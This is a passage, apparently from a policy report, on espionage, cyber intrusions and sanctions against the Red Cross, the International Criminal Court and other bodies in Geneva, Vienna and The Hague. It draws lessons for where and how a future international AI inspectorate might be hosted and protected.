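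Existing law protects aid organizations during armed conflict. Rodenhäuser and colleagues argue that destroying, altering or encrypting these organizations' data would unlawfully interfere with relief work. Spies usually copy data without damaging it. This is a harder case, and Rodenhäuser and colleagues say only that such copying may be difficult to reconcile with the letter and spirit of the law.

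*Humanitarian data and digital infrastructures must be protected against digital threats* (ICRC, 2022) asked states at the UN to affirm that humanitarian data must never be a target. Two years later, states and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement adopted a resolution by consensus, *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, 2024). It expresses "deep concern" about data breaches and calls on states and warring parties to protect humanitarian personnel and objects, including from cyber operations, but it does not include the flat prohibition the ICRC had asked for. It also recalls that the laws of war apply only in armed conflict, and says that how they apply to computer networks needs further study. The resolution contains no rule against a government copying tracing records in peacetime to find its exiles.

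The ICRC's legal adviser called the resolution a landmark but only a first step (Rodenhauser, in *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference*). More than 100 states and other participants have since discussed the law in greater depth. In July 2026 the ICRC told a UN meeting that the document setting out their conclusions was still forthcoming. A draft resolution of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies in humanitarian action* (2026), calls on its own members to prepare for data breaches and support the people affected. It is on the agenda of the movement's Geneva meeting of 3–4 December 2026.

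### A red cross for servers

The 2024 resolution also encouraged the ICRC to keep working on a digital emblem, the computer equivalent of the red cross on a hospital roof. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, the ICRC has studied the idea since 2020 and on 9 July 2026 presented a prototype developed with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The emblem is a digital signature certifying that a system belongs to a protected organization.

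Before attacking a server, a military hacker would check whether it carried a digital emblem. The check has to confirm that the emblem is genuine and that a state or another competent body has authorised it, because otherwise armies could mark their own servers. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker et al., 2026), a draft of technical requirements, explains that the check also has to be undetectable. If owners could detect checks, they could treat each one as a warning of an attack, and attackers would stop checking. Owners must also be able to remove an emblem without leaving a trace, because it could attract attacks as well as deter them.

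The emblem is still years from general use. The ICRC expects several more years of testing, and states would have to add the emblem to the Geneva Conventions' rules by amending a technical annex to a 1977 protocol or negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, had planned to submit the requirements for final working group review by November 2025 (IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*), but they were still a working draft in July 2026. A related report from the UN's telecommunications agency is due in January 2028 (ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*).

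An emblem would probably not have stopped the 2022 breach. The hackers tailored their code to individual servers and stayed for ten weeks, so they must have had a good idea whose data they were reading. An emblem could do more to prevent attacks by soldiers ordered to obey the laws of war, and it would make it harder for anyone to claim ignorance afterwards.

Treaty inspectorates would gain even less from the current plans. The draft by Fainchtein and colleagues lists the OPCW and the IAEA as possible users, but for marking shipments of chemicals and nuclear material, not for protecting the computers that hold their files.

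## Spies, hackers and sanctions at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague keeps records as sensitive as the Red Cross's tracing files, because they include the names of witnesses to war crimes. Since 2022 the Court has faced a Russian officer posing as an intern, two intrusions into its network, reported Israeli surveillance of its prosecutors, and American sanctions that threaten its access to software.

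The Court began work in 2002 under the Rome Statute, a treaty that 125 states have joined. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can also try citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, and that power has brought it into conflict with three non-members: Russia, Israel and the United States. In March 2023 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In November 2024 they issued one for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza.

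### The intern with a Brazilian passport

In April 2022 a man travelling as a Brazilian named Viktor Muller Ferreira landed in the Netherlands to begin an internship at the Court. Border officers refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil. Two months later the Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, announced that he was Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer.

He had spent more than a decade building his cover. The AIVD published a four-page life story in Portuguese that he probably wrote around 2010 to help him memorise it. It includes details such as a crush on a geography teacher and a dislike of fish that he blamed on growing up near a port. New acquaintances are more likely to ask about such things than to examine a passport.

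According to the American prosecutors who charged him in March 2023, Cherkasov used a fraudulent birth certificate to obtain genuine Brazilian identity documents. He then took a degree at Trinity College Dublin and a master's at Johns Hopkins University in Washington. Eugene Finkel, a professor at Johns Hopkins, later said he had written Cherkasov a reference for the Court. A recruiter checking the application would have found a genuine passport, real degrees and a reference written in good faith, even though the identity was false.

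The Court opened its investigation in Ukraine only a month before he arrived. He had begun building his cover long before that, so the GRU probably prepared him for whatever opportunities came up rather than for this one. The AIVD thought he could have collected information, recruited sources, got into the Court's computer systems and perhaps influenced its cases. An intern would have had a desk and a login inside the building, whereas the GRU team at the OPCW had to try to get into the network from a car park with an antenna.

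The Court later called this an "almost successful" attempt to plant a hostile intelligence officer. The AIVD has not explained how it identified Cherkasov, and nothing public suggests that the Court's own checks raised any doubts about him. A ban on hiring Russians would not have kept him out, because his papers came from Brazil, a member of the Court. An AI inspectorate that recruited internationally would also depend on how carefully dozens of governments issue birth certificates and passports.

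A Brazilian court sentenced Cherkasov to 15 years in prison for using false documents, and an appeal reduced this to about five. Russia asked for his extradition, claiming he was a drug trafficker. In mid-2025 he was still in prison in Brazil, according to The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new ‘sophisticated’ attack*, and it was unclear whether he would go to Russia or the United States.

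### The intrusion of September 2023

The Court's monitoring system detected an intrusion in mid-September 2023, and the Court announced it on 19 September. A month later, the Court said the evidence so far indicated "a targeted and sophisticated attack with the objective of espionage" (ICC, 2023). It could not confirm who was responsible, and the Dutch authorities had opened a criminal investigation.

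The Court did not explain why it thought the aim was espionage. CCDCOE's *ICC data breach (2023)* lists other unknowns, including how the intruders got in, whether they used malware and whether they copied anything. Some sources alleged a leak of highly sensitive documents, but the Court has not confirmed one. The Court told the public more than the UN did about the UN's 2019 breach, but far less than the Red Cross did in 2022 about its own.

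Some accounts mistakenly attribute the intrusion to Cherkasov, who never started work at the Court and had been back in Brazil for 17 months by September 2023. The mistake may come from the Court's own press release, which mentioned the false intern in a list of other recent threats. Russia had a motive, because the Court had issued an arrest warrant for Putin six months earlier, and Russia had issued its own warrants for the Court's judges. Other governments whose officials the Court was investigating also had a motive.

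The intrusion also affected outside lawyers. The president of the Court's bar association said that those representing defendants and victims were subject to the same emergency security measures as staff, though neither she nor the Court disclosed what the measures were. Outside lawyers who use a court's network share its security risks, and their files may show how they plan to challenge a witness.

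A court also has to worry about intruders changing its files. In August 2023, a month before the intrusion, the prosecutor, Karim Khan, warned that altering the Court's data or leaking its confidential information could obstruct justice, an offence that the Court can prosecute. The GRU had already published altered medical records after hacking WADA. An intrusion might weaken evidence at trial even if nothing was altered, because a defence lawyer could ask how the judges know that a file is still the one the witness handed over. A court can answer that question if it keeps a separate record that shows whether a file has changed, and if the intruders could not reach that record.

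The Court also began preparing for possible risks to victims, witnesses and its own officials, and for disinformation campaigns meant to discredit it.

### Another incident in June 2025

On 30 June 2025 the ICC announced that it had detected a "new, sophisticated and targeted" incident late the previous week and had contained it (ICC, 2025). The Court called it the second of this type in recent years, which suggests it resembled the 2023 espionage. In its statement, however, the Court gave no motive and did not say whether the intruders had reached any case files.

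The Court said it had discovered the incident "swiftly". Outsiders cannot judge that claim without knowing when the intruders entered, because a security team can contain an intrusion within hours of the first alarm even if it began months earlier. The Court also said it was assessing the impact across the whole organization, but it does not appear to have published the results.

Withholding details makes sense in the first weeks, while intruders may still be inside the network. But more than three years after the first intrusion, the Court could probably describe the method without helping anyone who used it. The Red Cross described the method used against it within months of its own breach.

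### Surveillance of prosecutors and Palestinian groups

Some spying on the Court may not have required access to its network. In *Surveillance and interference*, Abraham and Rapoport (2024) described a nine-year Israeli operation to stop the Court from investigating alleged war crimes in the Palestinian territories. Their magazine, +972, investigated the operation jointly with the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian.

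According to the investigation, Israeli agencies had routinely monitored Khan, his predecessor Fatou Bensouda, and dozens of other Court and UN officials since 2015. They also read material that the Palestinian Authority submitted to the prosecutor and spied on employees of four Palestinian human rights organizations whose submissions were central to the case. One source said Netanyahu was "obsessed" with finding out what the Court was receiving.

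Israel controls the infrastructure of the Palestinian telephone networks, so its analysts could record a prosecutor's call to anyone in the West Bank or Gaza without access to the prosecutor's phone. The NSA could tap the UN's internet line in a similar way, from the telephone company's side. Sources said Israel's domestic security service also used Pegasus, a commercial spyware program that takes over a phone, against the human rights groups. One intelligence source said a priority was to learn who was collecting testimony and which victims they were persuading to give it.

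A secret team of government lawyers and diplomats allegedly used intelligence from the operation to prepare for confidential meetings in The Hague, where they tried to make Bensouda doubt that she had jurisdiction. The military allegedly also used it to retroactively open investigations into incidents that interested the Court. Under the Rome Statute, the Court can take a case only if the national authorities are unwilling or unable to pursue it genuinely. If Israel knew which incidents the prosecutor was studying, it could investigate them itself and argue that the Court had to leave those cases to Israel.

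Iran had similarly used the IAEA's questions about Arak to prepare answers before the inspectors arrived. An AI company that learned what an employee had reported could also start an internal inquiry into the same matter, then tell the inspectors it was already dealing with the problem.

The Guardian reported that the Mossad ran a parallel operation to find compromising information on Bensouda and her family. Its former head, Yossi Cohen, personally tried to win her over, according to people familiar with his activities, and she came to fear for her safety.

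Abraham and Rapoport based their account on interviews with more than two dozen people, including current and former Israeli intelligence officers and officials, former Court officials, diplomats and lawyers. These sources came from both sides of the operation, and some described work they had seen from the inside. But most were anonymous, and the journalists did not publish any intercepts. The evidence is weaker than the NSA files that Snowden copied, though much stronger than the unnamed sources behind the rumours that Hans Blix's phone had been bugged.

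Israel denied the report. Netanyahu's office said the journalists' questions were full of false and unfounded allegations meant to hurt the country, and the military said it did not conduct surveillance or other intelligence operations against the Court. The military's denial does not rule out spying on the Palestinian groups. It might also not cover a call with someone at the Court that analysts recorded because they were monitoring the Palestinian on the line, as the NSA may have recorded Mohamed ElBaradei by listening to Iranian diplomats.

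### Sanctions on judges, prosecutors and human rights groups

Donald Trump's executive order of 6 February 2025 allowed the American government to freeze the US assets of people involved in the Court's cases against Americans or Israelis, and to bar them and their families from the United States. The order cited the warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Khan was the first person sanctioned under the order.

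The United States then imposed several more rounds of sanctions. In August 2025 it sanctioned two judges and both deputy prosecutors, according to Washington Examiner's *Rubio announces sanctions against four more International Criminal Court officials*. That December it sanctioned two appeals judges who had just rejected an Israeli challenge, according to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025). On 18 August 2026 it sanctioned the Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye, as Human Rights Watch reported in *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026).

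By then the list included nine of the Court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former prosecutor and one staff member, Seye. These figures come from a Court press release, *The ICC Strongly Rejects New US Sanctions Designations*, which C0RI0LANUS (2026) reposted on a news forum. Seye's listing showed the Court's other employees that they could face sanctions without holding elected office.

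On 4 September 2025 the United States also used the order to sanction three Palestinian human rights organizations that had supplied the Court with evidence: Al-Haq, Al Mezan and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights. RegAlert's *Publication of International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations Web General License 10* (2025) shows that others had until 4 October to wind down dealings with them. The State Department titled its announcement "Sanctioning Foreign NGOs Directly Engaged in ICC's Illegitimate Targeting of Israel". All three were among the four groups that Israeli intelligence had reportedly spied on.

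The groups soon lost data as well as money. The Intercept reported in November 2025 that YouTube had deleted their accounts and more than 700 videos, many of which documented alleged Israeli abuses. YouTube confirmed that it deleted them because of the sanctions. The groups may have kept copies, but the deletions made it harder for anyone else to find the footage or check where it came from.

### The listing of the Court itself

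On 9 October 2026 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added the whole Court to its main sanctions list (OFAC, *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office*, 2026). All the Court's property in the United States, or held by Americans elsewhere, is now frozen, and whoever holds it must report it to the Treasury, according to the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions (*October 9, 2026*, 2026). Americans may not deal with the Court unless a licence or exception allows it.

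The Treasury issued four licences on the same day. One permits the transactions the Court needs to keep operating, but only for 180 days. The other three cover telecommunications and business software, staff pensions, and certain detainees. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the sanctions are due to take effect on 7 April 2027. The operating licence expires that day. The listing has been in force since October, but the licence suspends much of its effect until then.

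Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying of the Court that the United States was "crippling its ability to operate". The State Department gave a more conditional purpose for the delay, to let member states show progress on American concerns. *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) calls this a six-month ultimatum. Washington wants the Court to try only citizens of its member states, which would end the cases against Israelis and Putin.

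Member states began their annual meeting on 30 November with no agreement on reforms in sight. Several diplomats told van den Berg privately that members could clarify whether the Court may prosecute sitting leaders of non-member countries. The bureau of the ICC Assembly of States Parties publicly called for the sanctions to be revoked immediately.

Some opponents of the sanctions are challenging them in American courts. Human Rights Watch and three other organizations sued the Trump administration on 11 August, and three of the Court's judges are suing to overturn their own listings, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) reported that the sanctions were hurting the Court financially and digitally and that its work sometimes felt impossible,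 but that it was still working and the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte would begin on 30 November as planned.

DAWN (2026), an American human rights group that opposes the policy and is also suing, says that an American who submits evidence to the Court without a licence now risks up to 20 years in prison. There is no sign that prosecutors have charged anyone for giving evidence, but the risk of even a shorter sentence could deter a potential witness.

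A government could sanction an AI inspectorate in the same way, and an engineer who sent it evidence of a violation might then be committing a crime. Whistleblower laws in the engineer's home country might not help, since many were written for reports to national authorities rather than to foreign or international bodies.

### The prosecutor's email and the move away from Microsoft

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address after the United States sanctioned him, and that he had switched to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft responded that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court, and that it had been in contact with the Court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

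These reports agree that Khan lost his email account. Neither Microsoft nor the Court has published enough to establish whether Microsoft cut him off or the Court did so to protect its contract. The difference matters for judging Microsoft's conduct, but much less for judging the risk, because in either case a foreign government's order led to a prosecutor losing access to his official mailbox within about three months, without anyone breaking into a computer.

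In October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. By late September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft software because it was preparing for further sanctions, according to ANP's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported instead that Microsoft had ended the relationship because of the sanctions. ANP's account fits better with the plan the Court had confirmed a year earlier.

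Two weeks later the Treasury issued the licence for software. According to the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining business software for the Court. A State Department spokesperson said that sanctions often include such exemptions when they serve American economic interests and national security. An order forcing Microsoft or Google to drop a customer suddenly would have given European governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

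The Court had reason to switch software despite the exemption, because the Treasury can withdraw a licence at any time and replacing an organization's software takes many months. If the Court had waited for the exemption to end, it would have had to move its files in a hurry, possibly without technical support from the company that held them.

Losing a supplier can also weaken an organization's defences against hackers. The UN and the Red Cross were slow to install security fixes, but a sanctioned organization might be unable to get them at all. It might also lose the monitoring service that would detect an intruder.

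American courts can also order a company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad, so others may be able to obtain files that the Court keeps with an American company. There is no public evidence that the United States has used such an order to get the Court's files. The sanctions require companies to freeze and report the Court's property, but it is unclear whether stored evidence counts as property.

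Leaving a large American supplier also creates security risks. After the 2023 intrusion, the Court had planned to improve its security partly by using more cloud services, in which an outside company runs the servers. Large cloud companies employ far more security specialists than a court could afford, and staff who are learning new software make mistakes. The Court had to weigh the risk of more break-ins against the risk that a government could switch off its systems. After October 2026, it is hard to argue that the Court overestimated the second risk.

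Other organizations may have to make the same choice. Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), suggested that the US government may see the Court as an "institutional pilot". An AI inspectorate would find it even harder to become independent of American suppliers, because it would probably need advanced chips and AI models and might have to get them from the companies it was inspecting.

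### What is known about harm to witnesses

No public evidence shows that anyone has harmed a witness using information from the intrusions of 2023 or 2025. In October 2023 the Court promised to contact people immediately and directly if it found that intruders had compromised their data. It has not disclosed whether it found any compromised data or warned anyone. It may have good reason to stay silent, because even announcing that it had warned witnesses in a particular case could help a government identify them.

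In May 2024, a Court spokesperson told the Guardian that no recent attack by a national intelligence agency had penetrated the Court's core evidence holdings. The Court is in the best position to know, but the wording is narrow. Emails, travel bookings and staff calendars may not count as core evidence, but any of them could show whom an investigator had met. The statement also came a year before the second intrusion, so it does not cover that attack.

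Evidence can leak before it reaches the Court. If the account of the Israeli operation is right, analysts read Palestinian submissions on the phones and networks of the people preparing them, which they could have done even if the Court's own servers were secure. The Court cannot protect a victim whose name an intelligence service has taken from a human rights worker's phone, and it may never learn of the theft.

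The effect of the sanctions on witnesses is even harder to measure. The ICC says the United States meant to intimidate people who cooperate with the Court. The sanctions on the three Palestinian groups support that view, since American officials openly punished them for working with the Court. Human rights groups often find victims, record their testimony and persuade them it is safe to speak. A group that cannot pay its staff will do less of this, and some of the people it would have approached may never learn that they could have testified.

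## Why spies gather in Vienna, Geneva and The Hague

The ICC and the OPCW are both in The Hague. Vienna has the IAEA, the UN drugs office and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a forum whose members include Russia and the United States. Geneva has the UN's main European office, its human rights office and the Red Cross. An intelligence service with a few officers in any of these cities can spy on several organizations at once, and on the delegations that come to meet them.

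### Cover, immunity and short journeys

Many intelligence officers abroad pose as diplomats. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host country's police may not arrest a diplomat or enter an embassy. If the host catches an officer spying under diplomatic cover, it can declare him persona non grata, which means he has to leave.

Cities with many international organizations have more diplomatic posts, because governments keep missions to the organizations as well as an embassy to the host country. When Austria expelled four Russian diplomats in October 2026, three worked at the embassy and the fourth at Russia's mission to the OSCE, according to ABC News' *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats linked to espionage, official says* (2026). A diplomat at such a mission is expected to meet foreign officials regularly, so an attempt to recruit one of them can look like ordinary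 work.

Spies can also operate from diplomatic buildings. In May 2026 Austria expelled three Russian embassy employees whom it suspected of using antennas on Russian diplomatic buildings to spy. The Austrian broadcaster ORF reported that the antennas could intercept data that international organizations in Vienna sent over satellite internet. Unlike the GRU's antenna outside the OPCW, one on an embassy roof can stay for years, because the police cannot go in and remove it. Nobody has published evidence of what Russia collected. The organizations may never find out, since receiving a satellite signal leaves no trace on the sender's network.

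Travel between the three cities is easy because Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands all belong to the Schengen area, which has no routine passport checks at its internal borders. An officer based in Vienna can meet a source in Geneva and return without leaving a border record. Since January 2026 the EU has required Russian diplomats to give notice before they travel to another member state. This hampers officers under diplomatic cover, but not those using a false identity, as Cherkasov did when he tried to become an intern at the ICC.

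### How many officers there are

The clearest published estimate comes from Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service. Its 2023 annual assessment said that about 220 people were accredited at Russia's missions in Bern and Geneva, and that at least a third of them, or more than 70, probably worked for Russian intelligence. The service ranked Switzerland among the European countries with the most Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, and attributed this partly to the international organizations the country hosts.

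The Austrian and Dutch governments have been less specific. Sylvia Mayer, head of Austria's domestic intelligence service (DSN), said in 2026 that espionage was becoming more important, according to the interior ministry (BMI), but she gave no number. In March 2022 the Dutch government expelled 17 Russians it said were intelligence officers under diplomatic cover. That figure includes only the officers it had identified and chose to expel.

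These figures cannot show which city has the most spies. They also cover only Russians, and host governments rarely publish estimates for friendly countries. Edward Snowden, for example, worked for the CIA in Geneva under diplomatic cover from 2007 to 2009.

### What the law punishes

Criminal law has little effect on diplomats with immunity. It matters more for the people they recruit, such as an employee of an organization, a technician with access to its servers, or someone they pay to photograph a building.

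Austria's main espionage offence covers anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria", with a sentence of six months to five years (JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*). An IAEA employee who sold inspection plans to a foreign government could therefore argue that he had harmed the agency but not Austria. Prosecutors could not rely on this offence, though they might charge him with another crime, such as hacking.

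Austria has been slow to change this. A justice minister announced a reform in 2024, but the government did not agree on a bill before that year's election. The justice ministry produced a new draft in April 2026, and the coalition parties were still negotiating over it in August, according to News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026). The government presented a bill on 11 November. ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026) reports that the bill would set a maximum sentence of five years for spying on international organizations or the EU, and double the maximum for spying on Austria to ten. The bill would also punish recruiting an agent and agreeing to become one. Parliament still has to approve it, so the old rule remains in force.

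Austria's espionage bill covers international organizations that have their seat in the country, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). It would protect the IAEA, but perhaps not talks between governments in a Vienna hotel, such as those on Iran's nuclear program.

Austria's opposition parties disagree about the bill. In *Schutz internationaler Organisationen vor Spionage längst überfällig* (2026), the Greens welcome it as closing a serious gap but still want a broader strategy against foreign influence. The far-right FPÖ objects in *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026) that the new offence of spying on EU bodies does not require the spy to act for a foreign power, and could therefore apply to a journalist investigating corruption in Brussels. The FPÖ has a political interest in making the bill sound sinister,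 and the offence, as the party quotes it, still requires a secret intelligence service, which would not include a newspaper. The wording still matters, because a law that protects an inspectorate from spies should not also threaten an employee who exposes misconduct inside it.

An older Austrian offence could cause an AI inspectorate more trouble. Anyone who runs or supports a military intelligence service in Austria for a foreign power or an intergovernmental body faces up to two years in prison (JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*). If an inspectorate in Vienna secretly collected reports on military AI systems, a hostile lawyer might argue that its informants were supporting such a service. The argument might well fail, but the inspectorate's agreement with Austria should rule it out in advance.

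The Swiss offence of political espionage is broader than Austria's. It covers spying for a foreign state to the detriment of Switzerland or its citizens, inhabitants or organizations, so it could apply when the victim is an official who lives in Geneva. The Swiss government must authorise any prosecution, as it did in 2015 in the case of the hotel used for the Iran talks, so ministers can stop a case that would damage relations with another country.

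Dutch espionage law used to focus on state secrets, so it did little to protect the files of a court or an inspectorate. Since 15 May 2025 it has also been a crime to pass on sensitive information that is not a state secret, or to do other covert work for a foreign government, knowing that this endangers certain interests. These include critical infrastructure, advanced technology and people's safety. The maximum sentence is eight years, or 12 in the most serious cases. An interpreter at the ICC who gave a foreign government a witness's address could fall under this law even though the address was never a Dutch state secret. Of the three countries, the Netherlands now gives prosecutors the broadest grounds for charging spies.

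### Expelling officers or keeping them out

Austria has expelled 18 Russian diplomats since 2020, eight of them since Beate Meinl-Reisinger became foreign minister in March 2025. It has also refused entry visas to diplomats in 63 cases since she took office. A refusal attracts less attention than an expulsion and stops an intelligence officer before he has met anyone in the country.

Austria has not always acted on its suspicions immediately. The four Russians it expelled in October had been on internal lists of suspects for some time, the magazine Profil reported, according to Meduza's *Austria orders expulsion of four Russian diplomats suspected of spying* (2026). An inquiry began in mid-August, after the news outlet Proekt published an investigation. Counterintelligence officers sometimes prefer to leave a known spy in place because they can follow him, whereas they would first have to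 identify his replacement. But Meinl-Reisinger explained the new policy by saying "we are no longer looking away", which suggests that earlier governments had also been reluctant to confront Russia.

Switzerland stayed out of the mass expulsions of Russian diplomats that followed the Skripal poisoning in 2018 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It decides case by case, and often, without any announcement, refuses accreditation or asks an officer to leave. This helps keep Geneva open to governments that are hostile to each other. It also means outsiders cannot tell how often Switzerland acts, and an organization in Geneva may not learn that one of its regular visitors was a spy unless the Swiss tell it privately.

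The Netherlands has been more open. In February 2023, a year after expelling the 17 officers, it limited Russia's embassy in The Hague to as many diplomats as the Netherlands had in Moscow. It said Russia kept trying to bring in intelligence officers under diplomatic cover.

### The breach at Austria's foreign ministry

On the night of 12 November 2026, the day after the Austrian government presented its espionage bill, someone broke into a website that an outside contractor ran for the foreign ministry. The intruder viewed the names and work contact details of staff in Vienna and at Austrian missions abroad, according to News.at's *Cyberangriff auf Außenministerium* (2026). The ministry noticed on 13 November, blocked the access, reported the breach to the cybersecurity and data protection authorities, and told the public a week later.

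No evidence links the breach to the bill or to any government. The ministry said it had not attributed the attack to anyone, according to *Hackers breach Austrian Foreign Ministry website, access diplomats' contact details* (Antoniuk, 2026). The breach coincided with a worldwide Microsoft outage, which Microsoft blamed on a software bug and infrastructure failures. The authorities have not established a connection between the breach and the outage.

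The stolen details are less sensitive than the Red Cross's tracing records, and many of these officials probably have the same information on their business cards. But if the intruder kept a copy, the complete list would be useful for spear-phishing. International organizations deal with the host's foreign ministry over visas, accreditation and security, so their staff are likely to open a message that appears to come from an official they know.

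An earlier, more serious attack on the ministry began around the end of 2019 and lasted several weeks. Austria's National Security Council described it as targeted intelligence gathering. In July 2026 all 27 EU states attributed it to Turla, a Russian hacking group, and Austria summoned Russia's ambassador, according to Voice of Vienna's *Austria Summons Russian Envoy Over Cyberattack* (2026). An organization that shares confidential plans with its host government has to consider that another country may be reading that government's files.

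### What a strong service can do for its guests, and to them

A host country's security service that can catch a team like the GRU's outside the OPCW can also follow an inspector to a meeting with an informant. The host issues the staff's residence permits, may know where they live, and can tap their communications, as the United States did at the UN.

Choosing a host with a weak service would not solve this, because it would leave the organization exposed to every other government with officers in the city, and a weak service may itself be easier to penetrate. Austria's former service, the BVT, lost the trust of foreign partners after police raided its offices in 2018, and Austria replaced it with the DSN in 2021. Under the bill published by the Bundeskanzleramt, the DSN's mandate includes protecting representatives of international organizations in line with Austria's obligations under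 international law.

Austria's audit office, the Rechnungshof (2026), found that the changing threat had increased the resources, including staff, that three ministries needed to counter espionage. It also stressed that managers must regularly check whether employees follow the rules against espionage. Host states can also help at little cost by publishing warnings, such as DSN's *Spione im Bewerbungsprozess* (2026), which alerts Austrian organizations and companies to spies who get in by applying for jobs.

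Physical protection and surveillance teams cost more. The Netherlands has agreed to host the special tribunal that Ukraine and the Council of Europe are setting up to try the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Russia's leaders are its main potential defendants, so it is an obvious target for Russian spies. Intelligence Online's *Face aux risques d'espionnage russe, La Haye fait monter la facture* (2026) reported in June that the Dutch authorities, having already won the right to host the tribunal, were seeking more money for security and working out the cost so that they could share it with others. The founders of an AI inspectorate should agree on who will pay for security before they choose a city, while several candidates are still competing and the founders can insist on good terms.

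### Where to put an AI inspectorate

A capable host such as the Netherlands offers the best protection against close-access operations. Its intelligence service has stopped one, its law covers more kinds of spying, and its government has been willing to expel officers. But the inspectorate would have to trust that service not to watch it, which would be hardest if the host also had leading AI companies. The Netherlands has few companies that train the most advanced models, but it is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to manufacture advanced AI chips. The Dutch government would therefore have its own interests in an agreement that restricted chips.

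A neutral host might be easier for rival powers to accept. The United States and China already have large missions in Geneva and Vienna, and an agreement that China regarded as an instrument of NATO would not last long. But military neutrality does not keep spies away, because both sides can staff large missions in a neutral capital, and its government may hesitate to expel their officers for fear of losing its reputation as a meeting place. Austria's current government is trying to stay neutral while being strict with spies, but its espionage bill is not yet law, and a later government could return to the old approach.

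The inspectorate could also divide its work between countries, for example by holding meetings of member states in Geneva, where governments already have diplomats, and receiving whistleblowers' reports at a small office in another country. Neither host could watch everything, and diplomats would have no reason to visit the office that dealt with sources. However, staff would have to travel and send messages between the sites, which would give spies more opportunities. The sites would also need separate networks and administrators, or intruders could move from one to the other, as they did at the UN in 2019.

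The most promising arrangement is probably a main seat in a country with a capable security service and no leading AI developer, and a separate office in another country for the most sensitive reports. Each host agreement should require the host to warn the inspectorate promptly of any threat it discovers, and should protect people who bring the inspectorate information from prosecution under the host's espionage laws. Even a friendly host could still spy on the inspectorate despite these terms, so the inspectorate would have to run its own encryption.

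## What naming, expelling and indicting the attackers achieved

When Dutch military intelligence caught four GRU officers outside the OPCW in April 2018, it put them on a plane to Moscow and said nothing in public. Six months later the Netherlands and its allies named the men, and the United States charged them. The EU imposed sanctions on them in 2020. Few attacks on international organizations have drawn such a strong response, so the case is a good test of what responses can achieve.

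### Expulsion instead of arrest

Onno Eichelsheim, the head of the MIVD, decided to expel the men. He said he wanted to end the threat to the OPCW as quickly as possible, and that this was a counterintelligence operation, not a police investigation, according to NL Times' *Intelligence service boss wanted Russian spies out of NL* (2018). The MIVD has no power to detain anyone. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told MPs that it did not need that power in a parliamentary debate that December, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *Spionage door Rusland*.

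The prime minister, Mark Rutte, said a further reason was to learn as much as possible about the men's activities (Dawn, 2018). Police could have seized the same equipment after an arrest. But a trial would have let defence lawyers ask how the MIVD had found the men, which it has never explained.

The men carried diplomatic passports but were not accredited in the Netherlands, so diplomatic immunity was not the obstacle. Bijleveld argued instead that they had not yet committed an offence, because the MIVD had stopped them in time. American prosecutors evidently disagreed, since they charged two of the men, Sotnikov and Minin, while describing only their trip to The Hague. This may be because the Americans accused them of conspiracy, which does not require a successful hack.

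An academic quoted by DutchNews.nl (2018) suggested that the Netherlands may have wanted to avoid damaging its relations with Russia, which were already tense over flight MH17. The six months of silence would be consistent with that explanation, or with the intelligence service wanting time to examine the laptops before Moscow knew what was on them.

### The disclosure and the charges

On 6 August 2018 the US Department of Justice asked Dutch prosecutors for legal assistance. The prosecutors sent information based on an official MIVD report, according to Bijleveld's letter to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2018). They also opened their own investigation but do not appear to have announced a result.

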